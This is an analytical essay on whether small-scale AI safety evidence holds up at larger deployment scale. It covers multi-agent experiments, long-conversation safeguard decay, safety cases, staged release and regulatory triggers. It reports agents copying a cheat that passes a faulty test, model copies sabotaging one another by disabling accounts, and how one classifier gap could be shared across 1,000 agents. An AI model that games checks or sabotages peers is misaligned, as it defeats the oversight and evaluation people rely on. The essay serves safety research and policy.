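Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. In one set-up with a single unlabelled cheat visible, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 did after one warning in the team chat, and 2 did after two. Once the cheat had been accepted in the record, however, 82 percent cheated despite a warning.

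### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. On the first of two problems, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 percent. Of agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

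That last comparison probably overstates the influence of a cheating neighbour. In the first round, at most 6 of a network's 191 live agents (3 percent) could have seen the planted cheat, yet 11 percent cheated. At least 8 percent of the others must have cheated without a cheating neighbour, so the 2 percent figure seems to be an average that includes groups where hardly anyone cheated. Those groups may include the agents given the second problem, all 3,055 of whom followed the rule even though every network had a planted cheater.

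The early cheating may have been a response to honest teammates' failures. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did when the record was empty. Those agents were influenced by seeing their teammates' work, but they weren't copying cheaters. The later rise to 30 percent is better evidence that cheating spread. The second problem shows that a cascade can also die out at once, and two problems are too few to tell which outcome is typical.

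Models also differ in how often they copy cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The 3/n rule puts an upper bound of about 3.6 percent on its rate of copying in this setting. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A developer therefore can't assume that all of a company's models are resistant because one is.

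The experiments gave agents an unusually strong temptation to cheat, because honest work could never pass. In most of the experiments, Vaid also planted the first cheat. The results are strong evidence that connected agents can behave very differently from the same agents alone, but we can't infer much from them about how often this happens in real use.

### Do teams multiply errors?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. The study tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and test, covering finance, web research, office work, software and planning. In independent teams, agents worked separately, and a final step joined their answers without checking them. In centralised teams, one agent assigned the work and checked the results. In decentralised teams, agents debated as equals, and hybrid teams combined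 these last two approaches.

The study's best-known numbers are in the last column below. The third column follows from the average success rates.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failures relative to one agent | Reported error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
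| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Independent agents failed only 1.18 times as often as a single agent, although Kim and colleagues report an amplification factor of 17.2 for them. The factor estimates, from the agents' logs, the extra work that coordination failures cause, rather than the increase in wrong answers. Its meaning for independent agents is unclear, because they don't coordinate and the study's own classification of errors records no coordination failures for them.

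The amplification factor was also not a significant predictor of success in the study's regression (p = 0.658). This doesn't prove that amplification is harmless, because Kim and colleagues gave each arrangement one fixed value for all six tests. With only five values, the regression could hardly separate the effect of amplification from the other differences between arrangements.

A simpler and more convincing result is that teams whose members checked one another's work made 22.7 percent fewer factual errors than single agents on average, while teams whose members worked independently made 4.6 percent more. When agents work independently, an error doesn't spread to other agents, but it reaches the final answer because no barrier stops it.

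Whether a team of agents does better than a single agent depends on the task. Centralised teams did 81 percent better at financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. These results measure performance, not safety. Failing the Minecraft task harms nobody, and a team that is good at its task may be just as good at a harmful one.

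### Copies of the same model

Members of an AI team are often copies of one model, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples of how similarly they can behave. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they all wrote programs that requested a slot many times a second, and in one run 2.4 million requests led to 117 accepted jobs. Repeating requests made some sense for a single agent but was ruinous when all of them did it, as can happen with retries in computer networks.

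Older models also did worse in bigger teams. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a game. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed code changes that were merged into the shared program fell steeply as teams grew. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided this problem by rarely editing one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared code and merged most of their changes.

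In the most worrying experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a model to convert the same program, each into a different language, without mentioning the other copies. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them, for instance by disabling their accounts or running scripts that repeatedly shut down their programs. Each instruction was harmless, and a test of any one agent would have found nothing wrong, because the conflict came from the combination. Similarly, the Mars Polar Lander crashed although its parts did what their specifications required.

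With Mythos 5, the newest model, 98 percent of 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not end. But the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace. Anthropic concludes that neither greater intelligence nor the alignment of individual models is enough by itself to produce coordination.

### A team of a thousand

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping, wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They started from a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the proof's route and 47 results from an earlier proof.

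Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. The separate sandboxes also solved a capacity problem. When agents had shared one machine, more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

The agents still shared a database of tasks and notes and a store of finished work, the kind of channels through which cheating spread in Vaid's teams. An important difference is that Anthropic's agents had to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, while the check on Vaid's agents was itself wrong. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. A proof checker is better still, but most work, such as a business plan, has no equivalent.

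If the classifier misses a certain kind of dangerous command, it misses it for all 1,000 agents, and an agent that finds the gap could describe it in the shared notes. The later review may catch what the classifier missed, though AI judges tend to make mistakes on the same actions. A run with 1,000 agents is therefore closer to one test of the barriers than to 1,000 independent tests. Martin calls it a toy experiment and says it suggests that such teams can reach ambitious goals within carefully designed boundaries.

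### Do longer tasks make errors less consistent?

Agents on long tasks have more chances to make a mistake, but the kind of mistake may change too. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and split their errors into two parts. *Bias* is how far the average result is from the right one. *Variance* is how much the results scatter around their own average. In the simplest version,

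error = bias² + variance

Suppose someone asks an agent to set a thermostat to 20°C, and each row below shows two runs.

| Settings | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23, 23 | 23 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 17, 23 | 20 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 20, 24 | 22 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |

The first agent behaves as if its target were 23°C. The second agent's error is just as large, but it has no consistent aim. Hägele and colleagues call the quantity in the last column *error-incoherence*. They measured it, or a related kind of scatter, for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI risk.

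Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Hard questions take longer, so to rule out difficulty as the explanation, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer half was clearly more incoherent, even though the two halves were about equally accurate.

Length may still be a symptom rather than a cause, because a model that gets confused on one attempt will probably write more and give a more erratic answer. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. So there is good evidence that errors are less predictable in long attempts, but not that extra steps always make them less predictable.

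Increasing model size did not eliminate inconsistent errors. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy.

### Does inconsistency mean more harm?

Hägele and colleagues expect that future AI systems will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour but will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This prediction is about the type of failure and not directly about the amount of harm, because incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 8 and a variance of 2, and a large one has 0.5 and 1.5. Incoherence rises from 20 to 75 percent, even though bias² and variance both shrink and total error falls from 10 to 2.

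Inconsistent errors are harder to find in a test that runs each task once, but easier to correct when someone can compare several attempts. In one experiment, averaging o4-mini's answers cut variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. This works less well for agents, because actions such as deleting a file can't be averaged. Consistent errors are easier to notice if the test includes the right situation, but every copy of the model fails in the same way at the same time.

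The comparison with industrial accidents is weaker than it sounds, because those accidents often have consistent causes. The T2 reactor exploded because of a flaw present in every batch, and the space shuttle's O-rings had shown warning signs for years. The gas leak that killed thousands in Bhopal also shows that a disaster can happen without a hostile goal. An unpredictable agent with access to a power grid could be as dangerous as a scheming one, though it would be less likely to work around the barriers on purpose.

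The finding also depends on the tasks having clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives matched what people wanted on their tasks, and worry that bias would come to dominate where the two differ. Vaid's agents faced a similar mismatch, because the check they had to pass rewarded the wrong answer. Once they could see a cheat that had been accepted, they failed very consistently.

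### Long conversations

Safeguards can become less reliable when ordinary users have long chats with a model. OpenAI acknowledged this in August 2025, after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes the company as writing that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation goes on. The company's example was a model that correctly points to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that its safeguards should prevent.

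A long conversation, like a long task, carries more risk than a short one even if the failure rate per reply is constant, because each reply is another chance to fail. OpenAI's statement describes a failure rate per reply that rises as the conversation gets longer, which is worse. To measure the rise, testers have to put the same risky message at the beginning of some conversations and late in others.

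Vaid's experiments provide a little evidence on how earlier events affect later behavior. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem then got a second problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Starting afresh may remove much of the effect of a long conversation, but a person in distress also needs the system to remember what they said an hour ago.

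OpenAI has worked on that second need. Its May 2026 post, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, announced updates that help the model notice risk that emerges gradually. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time*, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52 percent in cases of possible harm to others and by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases.

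These percentages are hard to interpret without the underlying rates. If they are relative increases in the share of safe replies, at most 66 percent of replies in the first group and 72 percent in the second were safe before the update, since the share can't exceed 100 percent afterwards. The test conversations were probably difficult, so safe replies should be more common in everyday use. The gains suggest that the weakness is at least partly correctable, but they don't measure how the failure rate changes between the tenth message and the two-hundredth.

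Long-running agents have produced a similar surprise. In July 2026 OpenAI described an internal model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had missed during limited use of the model inside the company. The length of the tasks may not have been the only reason, because the model was also new. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what staff had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under continued monitoring.

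## What would make small-scale evidence count for a larger deployment?

Developers can rarely test a system at full scale before they release it, so they have to argue from a smaller trial. Suppose an AI filter misses 5 of 100,000 dangerous requests in a trial, and its developer expects it to miss about 50 in a million such requests. Because the trial had only 5 misses, chance alone means the expected number could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 117. The forecast also depends on five premises that developers often leave unstated.

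| Premise | A check that could refute it |
|---|---|
| The operating conditions are the same | Sample real requests and look for kinds that the trial left out |
| The same mechanisms cause failures | Go beyond the trial's range of size, temperature or task length, and see whether the failure rate changes |
| Every barrier stays within its capacity | Run a load test that raises demand past the expected peak until the barrier fails |
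| Failures stay independent | Measure how often barriers fail together, and run a trial with the agents connected |
| The system has not changed since the trial | Compare versions, and rerun the trial's tests after each update |

If the conditions, the mechanisms or the system have changed, the trial measured the failure rate of a different setup. If a barrier is overloaded, the measured rate may have been right for the trial, but the actual rate rises with use. If the only problem is that misses are not independent, the developer may still be right to expect 50 of them, but they could all happen on the same afternoon.

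Developers can measure joint failures with little extra work. Suppose a filter and a monitor each miss 5 percent of dangerous requests. If the filter misses 50 out of 1,000, the developer only has to check the monitor's results on those 50. If the two fail independently, the monitor should miss two or three of them.

For connected agents, testers can plant one failure and count how many further failures it causes directly. If the average across trials is above 1, a cascade in a large team could grow far bigger than any possible in a small one. Such trials are harder to arrange when the agents belong to different companies. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI safety priorities with more than 100 contributors, cites a warning that commercial secrecy can complicate joint testing.

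The last premise can fail even if nobody updates the model, because an agent with a lasting memory changes every day. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, point out that such an agent may store a false or malicious note and later treat it as knowledge. Their paper is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how often this happens.

Passing a check makes a premise more credible without proving it. A developer who is 90 percent sure of each of the five premises, for unrelated reasons, should be only 59 percent sure that all five hold.

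### Safety cases

Engineers in several hazardous industries have to write this kind of reasoning down as a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

A safety case for the filter might start with the claim that it misses fewer than one in 5,000 dangerous requests in public use. Whoever writes it would divide this into smaller claims, such as the five premises, and give evidence for each. They must also explain why the evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published AI framework for skipping this step and attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. A model's failure on a hacking test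 supports such a claim only if the test was hard enough and the model was trying.

Researchers have adapted safety cases to the most capable AI models since 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety policies. The UK AI Security Institute has published sketches of several types. One is an argument that a model can't carry out a serious cyberattack. Another is about AI control, which uses safeguards meant to work even if the model tries to get around them. An inability argument can't transfer to a much more capable model, because it depends on what the model can't do. A control argument might transfer, but only after the safeguards are tested again with the stronger model.

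Feakins and colleagues object that most of this work assesses a model only at release, and calls it safe because its developer found nothing wrong. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its makers took throughout development, and that testing is only one part of the case for its safety. They want the safety case for an AI system to begin with the design and continue until the system is retired.

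This objection is strong where a system keeps changing or growing, since a document written at release can't cover later changes. The comparison with engines is less helpful, because engineers can calculate the stress on a turbine blade, but nobody can yet derive a language model's behaviour from its design. Developers therefore have to rely more on tests, though they can also defend some design choices, such as removing information about weapons from the training data.

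A safety case can also become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision someone has already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that writing safety cases harms how developers think, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Authors can reduce this danger by stating in advance which results would make them withdraw the case. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that safety cases also report how safety changes over time in realistic work.

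### Release in stages

A developer who can't check every premise beforehand can expand in steps and stop if something goes wrong. Suppose a model has an unknown fault that does serious harm once in 100,000 uses. Ten million uses would lead to about 100 harms. Suppose the developer instead allows 10,000 uses, then 100,000, then a million, then ten million, and stops after any stage that includes a harm. If the developer notices every harm, the fault does harm about four times on average.

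Smaller steps limit the damage further but take longer. After n uses without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n under the 3/n rule. At that rate, doubling the total would add n uses and about three failures, while multiplying it by ten would add 9n uses and about 27 failures. Going from 1,000 uses to a billion takes about 20 doublings but only six tenfold steps.

A *stopping rule* states what counts as a failure, how many failures are too many and who halts the expansion. Developers should set it before the first stage, because people find reasons to continue once they have started. T2 Laboratories kept going after three of its first ten full-scale batches overheated. Developers also need to be able to stop, and they can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) therefore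 suggests holding back the downloadable version at first and widening access as monitoring allows.

Agents can gain independence in stages too. Bengio and colleagues describe an approach from Amazon Web Services in which agents start under mandatory human oversight and automatically lose some freedom after a security incident. They conclude that approving an agent once isn't enough, and that developers have to keep reassessing agents in use.

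Staged release works best when each stage is a larger version of the one before, but later stages may differ in more than size. A model's first users are often staff or volunteers, while criminals and other companies' AI agents may arrive only after a wide release. Some failures happen only at large numbers, since a thousand driverless cars can block a city's streets in a way that a hundred can't. The early stages of Utah's prescribing pilot may likewise include none of the unusual patients whom the AI would mishandle.

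A staged release also tests the system on the public, who bear the risk. For effects on mental health, Bengio and colleagues recommend cautious, graduated release "as in clinical trials". But patients in a clinical trial agree to take part, and the EU's AI Act requires consent and a withdrawal plan for formal tests of high-risk AI. A chatbot user may not know that the release is at an early stage, and a cyclist next to a driverless car has not agreed to take part. Releasing to everyone at once would usually be worse for both, so the lack of consent is a reason to do more testing beforehand rather than to skip the stages.

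### Loosening the coupling

Developers can also change the deployment so that it depends less on the premises. If 1,000 agents can't affect one another, tests of a single agent are much stronger evidence about all of them.

A *rate limit* caps how many requests a person or program can make in a given time. If reviewers have shown in a trial that they can handle 50 requests an hour, a limit of 50 an hour keeps their workload within the range tested. Requests above the limit have to wait, and demand often peaks in emergencies, when waiting does the most harm.

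A company can keep a failure in one place by dividing its users into ten groups, each with its own servers and reviewers, and updating one group at a time. A faulty update then reaches a tenth of the users before anyone notices, but an urgent security fix also takes longer to reach everyone.

Separate groups also lose the advantage of sharing staff. If reviews take one minute and ten reviewers are busy 90 percent of the time, they answer in about 1.7 minutes when they share a queue, but in ten minutes when each has a separate one. With separate queues, the company would need eight more reviewers to cut the time to two minutes, which is still slightly slower than the original ten sharing a queue. Managers who see 18 reviewers busy half the time may well decide to cut some or send them more work.

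Kasneci and Kasneci propose letting an agent suggest actions while a separate system decides whether to allow them. Low-risk actions go through automatically, medium-risk actions need a person's confirmation, and high-risk actions need an independent check. This gives people fewer requests to judge, which should help if their attention fades with repetition. However, someone has to sort the actions correctly, and many low-risk actions can together cause harm.

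### Does a growing robotaxi fleet need new permission?

The California Public Utilities Commission requires a 30-day attestation from companies that want to carry passengers in driverless cars, to ensure that a fleet first gains experience on the state's roads. In January 2026, weeks after the San Francisco blackout, the Commission asked whether a company should submit a new attestation when it changes where or how its cars operate in ways that affect passenger safety, for example by adding freeways.

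Waymo answered that this makes sense for newcomers but not for companies whose cars already have that experience. Companies already have to update their passenger safety plans when such changes affect them. Waymo also asked for annual instead of quarterly data reports for companies that have held a driverless permit for at least three years. It opposed a standard for how quickly support staff must answer passengers, because staffing needs change as fleets grow and cars handle more by themselves.

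In December, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, and Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, called for stricter robotaxi rules. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, both want extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size, to ensure its operator can handle large-scale failures. Koopman wants proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake, and Cummings wants backup for the remote staff who help cars in difficulty.

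Waymo is right about much of what a single car does. Every new car runs software that has already driven millions of miles. Another 30 ordinary days would be very unlikely to include a citywide blackout, so a new attestation would provide little evidence about such events. Delay would also mean more injuries if the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, as Waymo's figures suggest.

Its argument is much weaker when applied to what the cars do together. Experience with a small fleet doesn't test whether the remote staff can support a large one. Waymo's later trouble with freeway closures suggests that experience can also be a poor guide to particular road conditions. Cummings and Koopman identify the right danger, but fleet size is a crude measure of it. The danger depends on how many cars could need help at once, compared with how many the staff can help.

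A load test would measure this directly. Suppose 800 cars are in a blacked-out area, each reaches a dark junction every four minutes, and one crossing in ten needs confirmation. That makes 20 requests a minute. If each request takes half a minute to handle, they keep ten people busy, and a team of 12 can keep up. If the cars ask at one crossing in five, or the fleet doubles, the work needs 20 people and the same team falls steadily further behind.

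These numbers are invented, and a company's own assumptions could be too optimistic. A regulator could therefore ask for the point at which the system fails and require a new test before the fleet grows past it. Waymo's fixes since the blackout should help in another blackout, but an earthquake might also block roads and cut the cars' connection to remote staff. A test based only on the last blackout would miss those problems, which are part of Koopman's concern.

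### Borrowing evidence from a similar model

AI companies release new models so often that repeating every test may seem wasteful. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, sets conditions for relying on an earlier model instead. Its safety chapter concerns what the European Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models" and covers *systemic risks*, such as large cyberattacks or people losing control of a model.

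The company first needs a *safe reference model*. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the company must know this model well, and the model must either have completed the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025. The company may then argue that its new model is "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the comparison as based partly on benchmark results.

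If the argument succeeds, the company doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to study that risk after release. If the model is similarly safe for every identified risk, the company can also skip six-monthly updates to its safety report.

This is reasonable for a small change to a well-tested model. But an older model can serve as the reference without having passed the Code's assessment, so the evidence for its safety may be little more than the absence of a known disaster. Similar benchmark scores can also hide different risks, as when two models score the same on single answers but behave differently over many attempts. If companies compare each model with the one before, small differences could add up, much as NASA came to accept more and more damage to the shuttle's seals. Comparing every new model with the same reference would prevent that.

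Two similar models can also be deployed very differently. The Code lists the number of users, access to tools and interactions with other AI systems as possible sources of risk. Showing that a new model resembles an old one is therefore not enough to show that it will be as safe with ten times as many users or in a team of agents.

### What should trigger a new assessment?

Under the Code, a company's safety report must state the foreseeable conditions in which its reasons for calling the risk acceptable would no longer hold. The company must update the report if one of them occurs. Other reasons to update it include a material change in the model's abilities, tools or use, a serious incident or near miss, and new evidence that the original tests didn't reflect real behaviour. If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

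Including near misses is wise, because they are usually more common than disasters and so give earlier warning. The rules are weaker on growth in use. A company can skip the six-monthly update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, even if it has gained millions of users. The rule about changed use may still apply, but the company is the first to judge whether a change is material. Companies must also run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, which may depend on time, user access or computing power. Each tenfold increase in users would be a sensible trigger point.

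Laws often rely on the computing power used in training. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Computing power is easy to count, and a company can estimate it before the model exists, while capabilities can only be tested afterward. But the same computing power now produces far more capable models than it once did. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that much of the recent growth in capability comes from better algorithms, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish added that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

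Suppose better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year. A capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁵ just over two years from now. A rule with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations would then miss models as capable as those it covers now.

Lowering the threshold causes the opposite problem. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies, but warned in 2025 that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. Anthropic nevertheless recommends 10²⁵ for large developers. 凤凰网 reports that McCandlish blames reliance on the higher threshold for leaving the attack on Hugging Face outside regulation. Restricting the rule to large developers would reduce the number of models covered, but would still include weak models along with strong ones.

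Another simple measure, *pretraining loss*, has a similar weakness. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that it doesn't reflect what the model learns later through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's article, lists three Claude Sonnet models with almost the same loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137 against 149 for its o3 model, even though GPT-4.5's loss was lower, and so better. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

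Regulators could instead base triggers on what models can do, or on how quickly that is changing. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold of the second kind in Anthropic's safety policy. The company reaches it when capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. This tracks the danger more closely than a count of operations does, but it is harder to apply. In November 2026 Anthropic said it might soon reach the threshold, while Cotra concluded from an outside investigation that it already had.
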